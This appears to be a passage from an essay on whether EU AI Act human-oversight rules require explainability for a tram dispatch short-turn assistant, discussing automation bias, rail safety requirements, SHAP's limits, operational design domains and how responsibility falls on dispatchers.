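In the 2025 talk on the Karlsruhe assistant, Beyer presented explainability as an AI Act requirement for such a tool. This is probably wrong, because Article 14, on human oversight, applies only to high-risk systems, and the draft guidelines give little reason to treat advice on short turns as high-risk.

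Even for those systems, the article doesn't prescribe SHAP or any other method. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the 2026 amendment, requires suppliers to enable the people overseeing the system to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. It mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account. For a short-turn assistant, a note that the software has no data on crowds would help dispatchers understand what it can and can't do better than a SHAP bar for the tram's delay would.

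The article also requires suppliers to help people stay aware of automation bias, its term for over-relying on a system's output. Awareness may not achieve much, since most of the pilots who were given recommendations overlooked the traffic in Hanover despite a warning. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on suppliers neglects the design and working conditions that cause over-reliance. Only the operator, for example, can give a dispatcher fewer vehicles to look after. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, says too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

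### A boundary for rail software

In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) write that many railway applications are high-risk and that explainable AI is needed for legal compliance. They all work for the train manufacturer Alstom. Their argument concerns automatic driving and other safety functions as well as maintenance, and it doesn't carry over to dispatch advice.

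They report that railways currently use AI only where safety doesn't depend on it. At the strictest rail safety level, a function must have less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, while AI developers typically aim for 80 to 99% accuracy. The two figures measure different things, since most wrong predictions aren't dangerous, but the gap explains why dispatch software has to work behind separate safety systems.

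Lefebvre Renard and colleagues also warn that SHAP can mislead when features are correlated. For now, they consider an explanation safe to trust only if the model is simple enough to understand directly, such as a small decision tree. If a regulator required faithful explanations of holding advice, the even-headway rule would meet that requirement more easily than a neural network explained with SHAP bars.

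DIN DKE SPEC 99004, a German specification from 2025, is the most useful rail guidance for local knowledge. It describes how to define an operational design domain, the conditions under which an AI system is supposed to work. For a short-turn assistant, these could include working passenger counters, normal track layout and no large event near the line. A person or an event calendar would have to supply the event information.

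Such a boundary could also create a new moral crumple zone. Elish describes how regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so a failed handover is by definition the pilot's error. Similarly, if a supplier excludes event days and leaves the dispatcher to notice them, every bad short turn during a festival becomes the dispatcher's fault. The operator can prevent this by making whoever maintains the event calendar responsible for switching off the advice for the affected stops before the evening shift begins.
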